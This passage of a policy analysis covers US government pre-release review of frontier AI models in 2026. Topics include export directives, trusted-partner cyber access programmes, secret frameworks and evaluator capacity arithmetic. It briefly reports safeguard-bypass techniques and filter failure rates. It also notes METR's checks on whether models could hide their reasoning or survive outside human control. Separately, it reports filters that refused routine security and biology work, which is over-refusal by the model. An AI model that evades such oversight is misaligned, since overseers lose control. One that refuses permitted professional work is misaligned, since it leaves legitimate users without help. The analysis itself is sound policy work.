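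Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the meantime the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also leads to more refusals when programmers ask for ordinary help. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had found inadequate. The department may have known something the testers didn't, but it hasn't published its reasons.

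Anthropic also made four commitments to the government.

1. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff on hand to help.
2. It will tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
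4. It will work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The law firm Steptoe treats these commitments as conditions of Fable's return, whereas Anthropic presents them as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. The commitments do not specify a number of days. Anthropic promised expanded access, but the government made no promise about when that access would end.

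Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate each method by how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes and how easily someone could find it. Unlike the classified benchmark, a published scale could serve as a trigger that both sides understand in advance.

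HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the government may get faster results than suing it. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day. But if companies follow it, those with the most at stake may never sue, and the legal limits of the export power will stay unclear.

### GPT-5.6 and the 20 partners

Two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken the day before with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved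 the model.

An unnamed source told Axios that the administration stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. According to this account, the White House hadn't become more heavy-handed and would have treated any model that strong the same way. The explanation is plausible, since two rival companies faced restrictions within two weeks of each other. This also counts against the theory that the June directive was only meant to punish Anthropic, which was in court with the administration at the time over military use of its models.

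On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them more mildly as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The list wasn't public, and Steptoe notes that companies could not apply to join it.

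OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. But it also gave its own reasons for caution. Sol, the strongest version, was OpenAI's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. It fell short of the company's "critical" threshold, but OpenAI admitted that no benchmark captures every misuse and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing the model in phases. Axios reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but not to so few partners.

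CAISI did the further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*), and the company opened the model to everyone on 9 July. A White House official objected to that wording, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". On CNBC, Altman called the process very productive and said there were things to improve next time.

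| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials first see it | In the weeks before launch | About a month before the limited release |
| First release | 9 June, Fable to everyone and Mythos to partners | 26 June, to about 20 companies |
| Government action | Binding export directive, three days after launch | Request to limit access, shortly before launch |
| Partial access | 26 June, Mythos for some US organisations | 26 June to 9 July |
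| General access | 1 July, Fable only | 9 July |

### A framework nobody may read

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies, and sources told Axios there were no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those who would know the details.

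The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official responded that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would broadcast them to everyone. That is legally true, but it is a weak reason to withhold the framework. Publishing the threshold might help a developer train a model just below it, or reveal to a foreign government what the NSA can measure. But it is hard to see what an attacker would learn from the number of days officials have to answer a question, or from the rules for choosing partners.

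Companies outside the scheme lose the most from its secrecy. A small developer can't find out whether its next model might be covered, or a power company how to become a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress gives a deliberately provocative example in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee a model before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. Nobody has reported this happening, but nobody outside the scheme could rule it out. Published criteria would at least make such a choice hard to defend. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. In mid-October, Conner still listed who had access to the framework as an open question.

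Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Gizmodo also describes a dispute inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to do this work.

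CAISI nevertheless kept its testing role, as its work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 shows, but outsiders can no longer see its findings. When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers, it at least released the number it had challenged. No comparable figures exist for AI models under the order.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests new models before release, and helped test Fable 5. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. One reason it gave was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The other was that American officials should go first "because they're American companies", according to Stan's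 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in American government systems is a risk whoever has it, and each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. The request also fits the sequence in the order, if the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners" who get a model after the US government. But the order lets the developer choose that sequence. The institute was also an experienced tester that had already worked on Anthropic's models, so excluding it probably made the tests worse.

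The companies complied with the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico, identified the model as Claude Mythos 5.1 in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The first omission may have been unrelated to the White House.

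About two weeks later the administration reversed its position. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Officials had made and then dropped a rule about who could test American models, and they published neither decision. Two days later, Conner was still asking whether the framework itself prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

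There appears to be no public account of how American officials reviewed the frontier models released in November, or whether they used the 30-day window. The best-documented delay that month was Anthropic's own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company announced on 30 November that it would hold back its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

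### When did the clock start and stop?

No formal 30-day window ran in June or July, because officials had not finished the benchmark they needed to designate models as covered. The two cases are still the best evidence of how the government behaves when it is worried about a model, and a framework written a few weeks later is unlikely to have changed all of that behavior.

It is impossible to say when the review of GPT-5.6 began. Axios reported on 26 June that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for the previous month, but a preview can be anything from a slide presentation to full access for testers. If the review began with the first preview, the government had about 30 days before the partners got the model, much as the order envisages. If it began when CAISI had everything it needed, the period may have been much shorter. An AI review needs a routine, recorded starting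 point, like the electronic registration of an encryption request.

The government got extra time without extending the window by asking OpenAI to start with a small group. It kept testing for 13 days while that group used the model. Officials could do the same after August, since a reviewer who runs out of days can ask the developer to keep the model at the partner stage a little longer. For the public, the length of the partner stage may matter more than the 30-day limit debated in May.

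Neither episode tested what happens at expiry, because neither restriction had a published end date. Both ended when officials were satisfied. In effect, the default was to keep waiting, as it is for a new medicine, but without the target date or written list of problems to fix that a medicine's maker gets.

Anthropic's experience also makes it unclear what a developer gains by finishing a review. The company had let the government test Fable 5 for weeks, but officials still had it withdrawn three days after launch. Other regulators can also reverse their decisions, but the FDA uses published grounds to stop a drug trial, and an encryption exporter has 14 days to answer late questions, compared with Anthropic's 90 minutes. An urgent danger can justify that speed, but leaving out the reasons is much harder to justify, because officials could have sent them under the confidentiality that protects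 the rest of the scheme.

### Was it voluntary?

The White House is right that the order did not require OpenAI to ask for permission, and no official has pointed to another law that did. The administration can also fairly say that its requests were short and specific, and that OpenAI had its model on general sale within two weeks. The Center for American Progress, which thinks the arrangement amounts to licensing, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

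But the directive of 12 June was an order, whatever the status of the scheme around it, and it changed the meaning of every later request. OpenAI explained its cooperation by calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that it expected consequences if it released the model to everyone immediately. Altman also said publicly that the company had planned an open launch, so OpenAI did something it didn't want to do because the government asked.

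This view extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. On the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

However, a licensing regime would normally be more predictable than this one. An applicant for a licence knows which form to send and can usually appeal a refusal. In the summer of 2026, a developer faced requests from two White House offices, a commerce secretary who wanted every agency to agree, and an export power that could take effect in an afternoon. Only the participants know whether the secret framework has made the process more orderly since August.

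## Trusted-partner access run by AI developers

AI developers held back models years before the US government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published their own copy.

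At each stage of GPT-2's release, the whole public got the same smaller model. In 2026, developers instead let people and organisations they have vetted use a model's strongest cyber capabilities, while everyone else gets a version that refuses most such work.

### Project Glasswing

Fortune (2026) revealed in March that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos. The company had accidentally made public a draft post describing the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to put this version, Mythos Preview, on general sale.

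Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations under *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic chose partners whose systems make up a large share of what attackers could target, but it listed no selection criteria. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

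Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. De Mooy counted only about half that many organisations for the summer, perhaps because the new ones first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

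### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. When a filter detected a request on a risky topic, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Fable is again available to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The filters make little difference to most users. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent.

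The same page reports that Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that anyone can buy, scored 81.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws when Anthropic switched off the model's safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could have, scored 78.3 percent. The public already had a model about as capable as the restricted one, so keeping that capability restricted depended on Opus's filters. A filter that stops 99 percent of harmful requests has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but the risk from repeated attempts is why it has to monitor what users do as well as block individual requests.

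### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Security workers apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October. Members also get reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, another of the company's general models. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
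|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with red teams, and testing firms | Organisations that test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised high-risk tests of power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
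| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they want to do.

Applicants for the Red Team tier have to prove more. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Its staff must have passed background checks. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

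Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into this tier in October, but tells other operators of critical infrastructure that most of them need only Defense Access.

No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and attacks that cause physical damage, among other things. It keeps data from members' use of Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this. People review what the automated monitoring flags.

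Checking identity before giving a user access to the model makes sense because models are poor at judging whether someone has permission. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, an earlier model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026 and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, is open to individuals as well as companies, and members who provide more proof that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers.

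In April the main benefit of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that it could also analyse compiled software without the source code. Defenders need this to examine malware, because its makers don't publish the source code.

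Individuals must be at least 18 and pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password. According to OpenAI, existing individual members had until 1 October to comply. Organisations must describe their security work and how they would use the model.

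OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant can't prove this with a certificate, so OpenAI has more room for judgement than Anthropic, which uses lists of documents. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks will not prevent all misuse and that the company also relies on its usual safeguards. Neither company appears to publish a running count of approved members.

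### The case for defenders first

Both companies argue that defenders should get strong models before attackers do. Once defenders have found and fixed a flaw, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't exploit that flaw. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, summarised Anthropic's reason for Glasswing as giving the whole software industry time to prepare.

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get equally capable tools, whether from a public release with weak filters, a leak or a rival's model. To prevent attacks on a flaw, defenders have to find it, write a patch and get users to install the patch before then. If these steps take 1, 8 and 4 weeks, a 12-week head start is one week too short. Early access still helps if defenders fix only some flaws in time, because attackers then have fewer to use.

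Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after the Glasswing announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this short gap with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Since June, Anthropic has usually offered the partner and public versions at the same time, so partners' advantage is now fewer filters rather than earlier access.

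### Did the fixes arrive in time?

Sixty-three days is shorter than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, which covers only the patch, not the time users take to install it. Glasswing's launch partners can presumably work faster than average because they employ many engineers and control their own updates. Volunteer projects can't work that fast, and many already had more reports than they could easily handle.

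Anthropic's figure of 10,000 serious flaws counts discoveries, so it doesn't show how many of them vendors had fixed by June. At the April launch, the company described three flaws that had been patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which keeps them secret for now but will let the company prove later that it knew them.

The early access very probably prevented some attacks, but it may well have been too short for most of the affected software, especially for industrial equipment that owners rarely update. Software that an older model has searched may also need another search when a newer model is released. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent on the test of rediscovering flaws, 11 points higher than Mythos 5.1.

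### Can partners keep the model and its findings secret?

Partners use Mythos on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so they can't copy the model. They could still share a login or have one stolen. They also hold lists of unpatched flaws, which are valuable to attackers even without the model. The suspected leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme involved this kind of information.

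If each partner had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak each month, as in the earlier example, going from 50 to 200 partners would raise the monthly chance of at least one leak from 5 percent to 18 percent. Anthropic's requirements should reduce this risk. Organisations in the higher tiers must use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and all members who connect through the API must replace long-lived keys at least every seven days.

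Attackers get hold of models that they aren't supposed to use. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which used illegally resold access. This shows that there is a market for other people's accounts, which an ID check at enrolment can't prevent, though it doesn't show that any Glasswing partner leaked.

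### Rivals and open-weight models

Anthropic warned in April that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers. OpenAI's "Mythos-like" GPT-5.6 went on general sale 93 days after the Glasswing announcement. OpenAI also had safeguards, so its release didn't simply give attackers the capabilities Anthropic had withheld, but the defenders' advantage then depended on both companies' filters.

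The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. Filters hinder attackers much less with these models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to refuse less. That lag would mean attackers either have models close to Mythos Preview now, eight months after its announcement, or will have them fairly soon, which no American list of partners can prevent.

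The British cyber agency also found attackers pairing cheap open models with automated tools. It described their attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On that evidence, open models had not yet given most attackers the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Defenders still had some of their lead in November, although attackers who know of such flaws have good reason to use them quietly.

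The argument for giving defenders access first is therefore convincing for a head start of a few months, but much less so for restricting capabilities indefinitely. The head start is most useful to organisations that can start searching for vulnerabilities on the first day and install patches quickly.

### Who is left out

Many defenders can neither pay to search their software for flaws nor repair the flaws they find. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that restricted access and high costs widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Anthropic has cut its price per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word) from $25 for input and $125 for output with Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 with Mythos 5.2. But searching a large program uses many tokens, and a small hospital may have nobody to repair the flaws.

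Such a hospital may benefit more from a security company that uses the model on its behalf. Anthropic allows this if it approves the service separately, the company's staff review the results before the customer gets them, and the customer does not give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, which helps volunteer projects that could not have become launch partners.

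The public model's filters were too broad for some defenders. According to a CSO article reposted on longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, found that Fable 5 sent routine work, including basic analysis after an attack, to the weaker model. Biologists had a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research because it passed on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

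Vetting can also exclude qualified people by mistake. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the outside identity check but still being rejected. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same person immediately. One complaint can't establish how common such errors are, but it supports having an appeal procedure.

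### Criteria for the government's partners

The government has published no criteria for its own trusted partners. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, without published criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish function-based criteria. These would select organisations for the work they do. For example, a small company that maintains software for dozens of water utilities might qualify ahead of a famous bank, because a flaw in its product would endanger more essential services. (The example is only an illustration, not part of the proposal.)

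A foreign intelligence service could exploit published criteria by setting up a testing firm, waiting a year and collecting the required certificates. Anthropic has published detailed requirements for Red Team Access despite this risk, and it relies on monitoring to catch members who deceive it. The government could do the same and keep only its background checks secret. It would also need rules for choosing among qualified applicants when places are limited.

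### A release that waits for better filters

On November 30, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches.

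The pause on releases has no end date and will last until a condition is met. It is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay applies to the start of training for the next model.

A condition suits this problem better than a date, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to build a good filter. With a fixed date, Anthropic might have to break a promise or release a model whose filter didn't work. But the company itself decides whether it has met its standard. Because its competitors are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, it will be under more pressure to decide that the filters are good enough as the pause gets longer. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to its models, so outsiders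 may be able to check whether the filters meet the standard.

Vetted users may not have to wait. On the day the essay was published, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud service for the US public sector. If partners also receive newer models during the pause, their advantage over everyone else will grow until Anthropic is satisfied with its filters.

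## Keeping review meaningful when releases come faster

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and a government that wants to review them all needs enough people to keep up. The amount of review work each model gets depends much more on the number of reviewers and the rate of releases than on the length of the review window, which companies and officials argued over in May 2026.

### The arithmetic of a review window

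Let λ be the number of models that arrive for review each week, *W* the length of the window in weeks, and *N* the number of evaluators. On average, λ × *W* models are under review at once, a result known in the mathematics of queues as Little's law. Each model gets *N* ÷ λ person-weeks of work, where a person-week is one evaluator working for one week, so lengthening the window doesn't increase the work each model gets.

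Suppose five developers submit models to a staff of 40 evaluators.

| Each developer releases every | Window | Models under review at once | Evaluators per model | Person-weeks per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 30 days | 3.6 | 11.2 | 48 |
| 6 weeks | 60 days | 7.1 | 5.6 | 48 |
| 3 weeks | 30 days | 7.1 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 3 weeks | 60 days | 14.3 | 2.8 | 24 |

Doubling the review window adds no capacity, because each model gets half as many evaluators for twice as long. The longer window does help with slow tests. If volunteers have to work with a model for six weeks before anyone can tell how much it helps them, the test can't be finished in 30 days, however many evaluators work on it.

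The figure of 48 person-weeks holds only if evaluators always have something to test. If all five developers submit on the same day every six weeks, a 30-day window leaves the evaluators idle for 12 days out of 42, and each model gets only about 34 person-weeks. A 42-day window would bring that back to 48.

When evaluators have more work than they can finish, the result depends on whether a model can be released without a decision once the review deadline passes. Suppose 40 evaluators review models from five developers, each developer releases a model every six weeks, and a proper review takes 60 person-weeks. If release is automatic after 30 days, each model gets 48 person-weeks and the evaluators skip a fifth of the work. If developers have to wait for a decision, the evaluators do all the work but fall behind by one model every six weeks. After a year, nearly nine models are waiting, and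 a new one waits 13 weeks before anyone starts reviewing it. By then its developer may have two newer models ready.

### How often models come out

Six weeks is a realistic interval between releases. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, which is about one release every six weeks if it used every version number in between. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It then announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The gaps are 56, 73, 61 and 63 days, but the true gaps may be shorter because this list may leave out smaller releases. By the autumn Anthropic had two new models within about a month.

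A 30-day review takes up about half of a nine-week gap between releases and more than two-thirds of a six-week one. If a developer released every three weeks, each version would enter review before the previous one had finished.

### How long evaluators get

Outside evaluators have usually had much less than 30 days. The table's figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled from developers' and evaluators' reports and a person spot-checked. METR and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.

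| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; a week |
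| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; a week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't publish these times, so the table may not be typical of the industry. It includes one clear case of a review that was too short. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take much longer to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

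The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. A separate standard, AEF-1, says substantially new systems often need at least as long. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so the American window is just long enough if the model works on the testers' computers from the first day and there are no public holidays.

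Much of the work needs skilled people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what it can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

Automation helps with some of this. According to NIST (2026), CAISI has built a system that generates attacks on AI agents, keeps the ones that work best and refines them. But IFP seems optimistic in expecting that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that models failed relatively few of the remaining tasks in its collection, though it still thought the collection could measure meaningfully higher scores. Evaluators who have to keep building harder tests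 have less time for each new model.

### What CAISI can handle

CAISI doesn't appear to publish its headcount, but its budget gives a rough ceiling. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026 would pay for about 29 employees, and the $15 million it has including a loan from a government technology fund would pay for about 43. Both figures assume it spends nothing on outside contracts or additional computing power. The staff of 40 in the example is therefore generous, especially as CAISI also evaluates Chinese models and writes technical standards.

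CAISI can borrow experts. It leads a task force with members from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies, and has agreements with outside groups such as METR and RAND. But these experts have other jobs, so they may not be free when three models need review at once.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million and 34 more posts for CAISI. NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with that money, or four without the increase. Five developers each releasing a model every six weeks would produce about 43 models a year. CAISI can test a model without publishing a report. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that total goes back to its founding.

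Twenty-seven million dollars would pay for about 77 people. If developers began releasing models every three weeks, 77 evaluators could spend about 46 person-weeks on each one, so the increase would only just offset the faster releases. CAISI would still have far less than the $84 million a year that IFP recommends. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

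Congress has been more cautious. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 authorising $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many critical technical experts CAISI may hire.

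Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mention several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. This is consistent with a staff shortage at CAISI, but it doesn't prove that CAISI missed the weaknesses, because CAISI shares results with developers in confidence.

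The centre has also lost leaders. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and the replacement resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might give them more influence, but the centre is small and would lose a large share of its expertise.

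### Reviewing fewer versions in full

If hiring can't keep up, officials can review fewer versions in full, for example by starting a full review only when a quick test shows a large enough gain in capability. Suppose 48 person-weeks are available per version, the quick test takes 6, and a third of new versions need a full review. Each full review can then have (48 − 6) × 3 = 126 person-weeks. If releases come twice as fast, only 24 person-weeks are available per version, but each full review can still have (24 − 6) × 3 = 54, more than the 48 each version got when all were reviewed in full.

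Encryption rules support this approach, since an exporter needs a new review when its product's speed in megabits per second crosses a published threshold. AI capability is harder to measure than speed. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate for the previous model, GPT-5, was 137 minutes, well inside that interval.

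Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual estimates, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, both estimates rose by about 28 percent. A trigger based on the difference between two models is therefore workable, but it can miss gains the test doesn't cover, as well as a series of small gains. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 18 percent, and five steps of that size would more than double the time horizon. Officials should therefore compare each version with the last one they reviewed in full instead of its immediate predecessor.

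Another way to save time is to review only what has changed, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own outside human control. To decide whether the new model was such a small improvement, METR ran its tests, read samples of the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI about changes in training and use. This took two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

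METR also projected the fastest plausible growth over the next six months and got a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it still considered too low for either danger. A government could use such a projection to grant a temporary clearance. For those six months, later versions would need only a brief check as long as they stayed below the projected level.

But an error in the original review carries over to every version that relies on it. METR also depended on statements from OpenAI that it couldn't verify, such as the claim that the company hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR warned that a breakthrough could make the projection wrong. It also didn't assess misuse, so its conclusion wouldn't help determine whether attackers could use the model to break into a bank.

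Pre-agreed change plans would let developers make some changes without even a brief check. The FDA's plans for medical devices show that this can work for an alarm that its maker retrains to meet fixed targets. For a general-purpose model, a plan could reasonably cover a stricter filter or a cheaper way of running the same model. It couldn't cover training that improves the model's general abilities, because nobody can list in advance what the model will learn to do. Approving each plan would also take reviewers' time at the start, and few device makers have applied for one.

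Self-classification would save officials the most work. American encryption exporters have used it for years, though the government may not learn of a mistake until more than a year later. A more basic problem for AI models is that developers can't apply the executive order's threshold, because it is classified. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept secret. A developer could use the screen to decide whether it has to submit a model.

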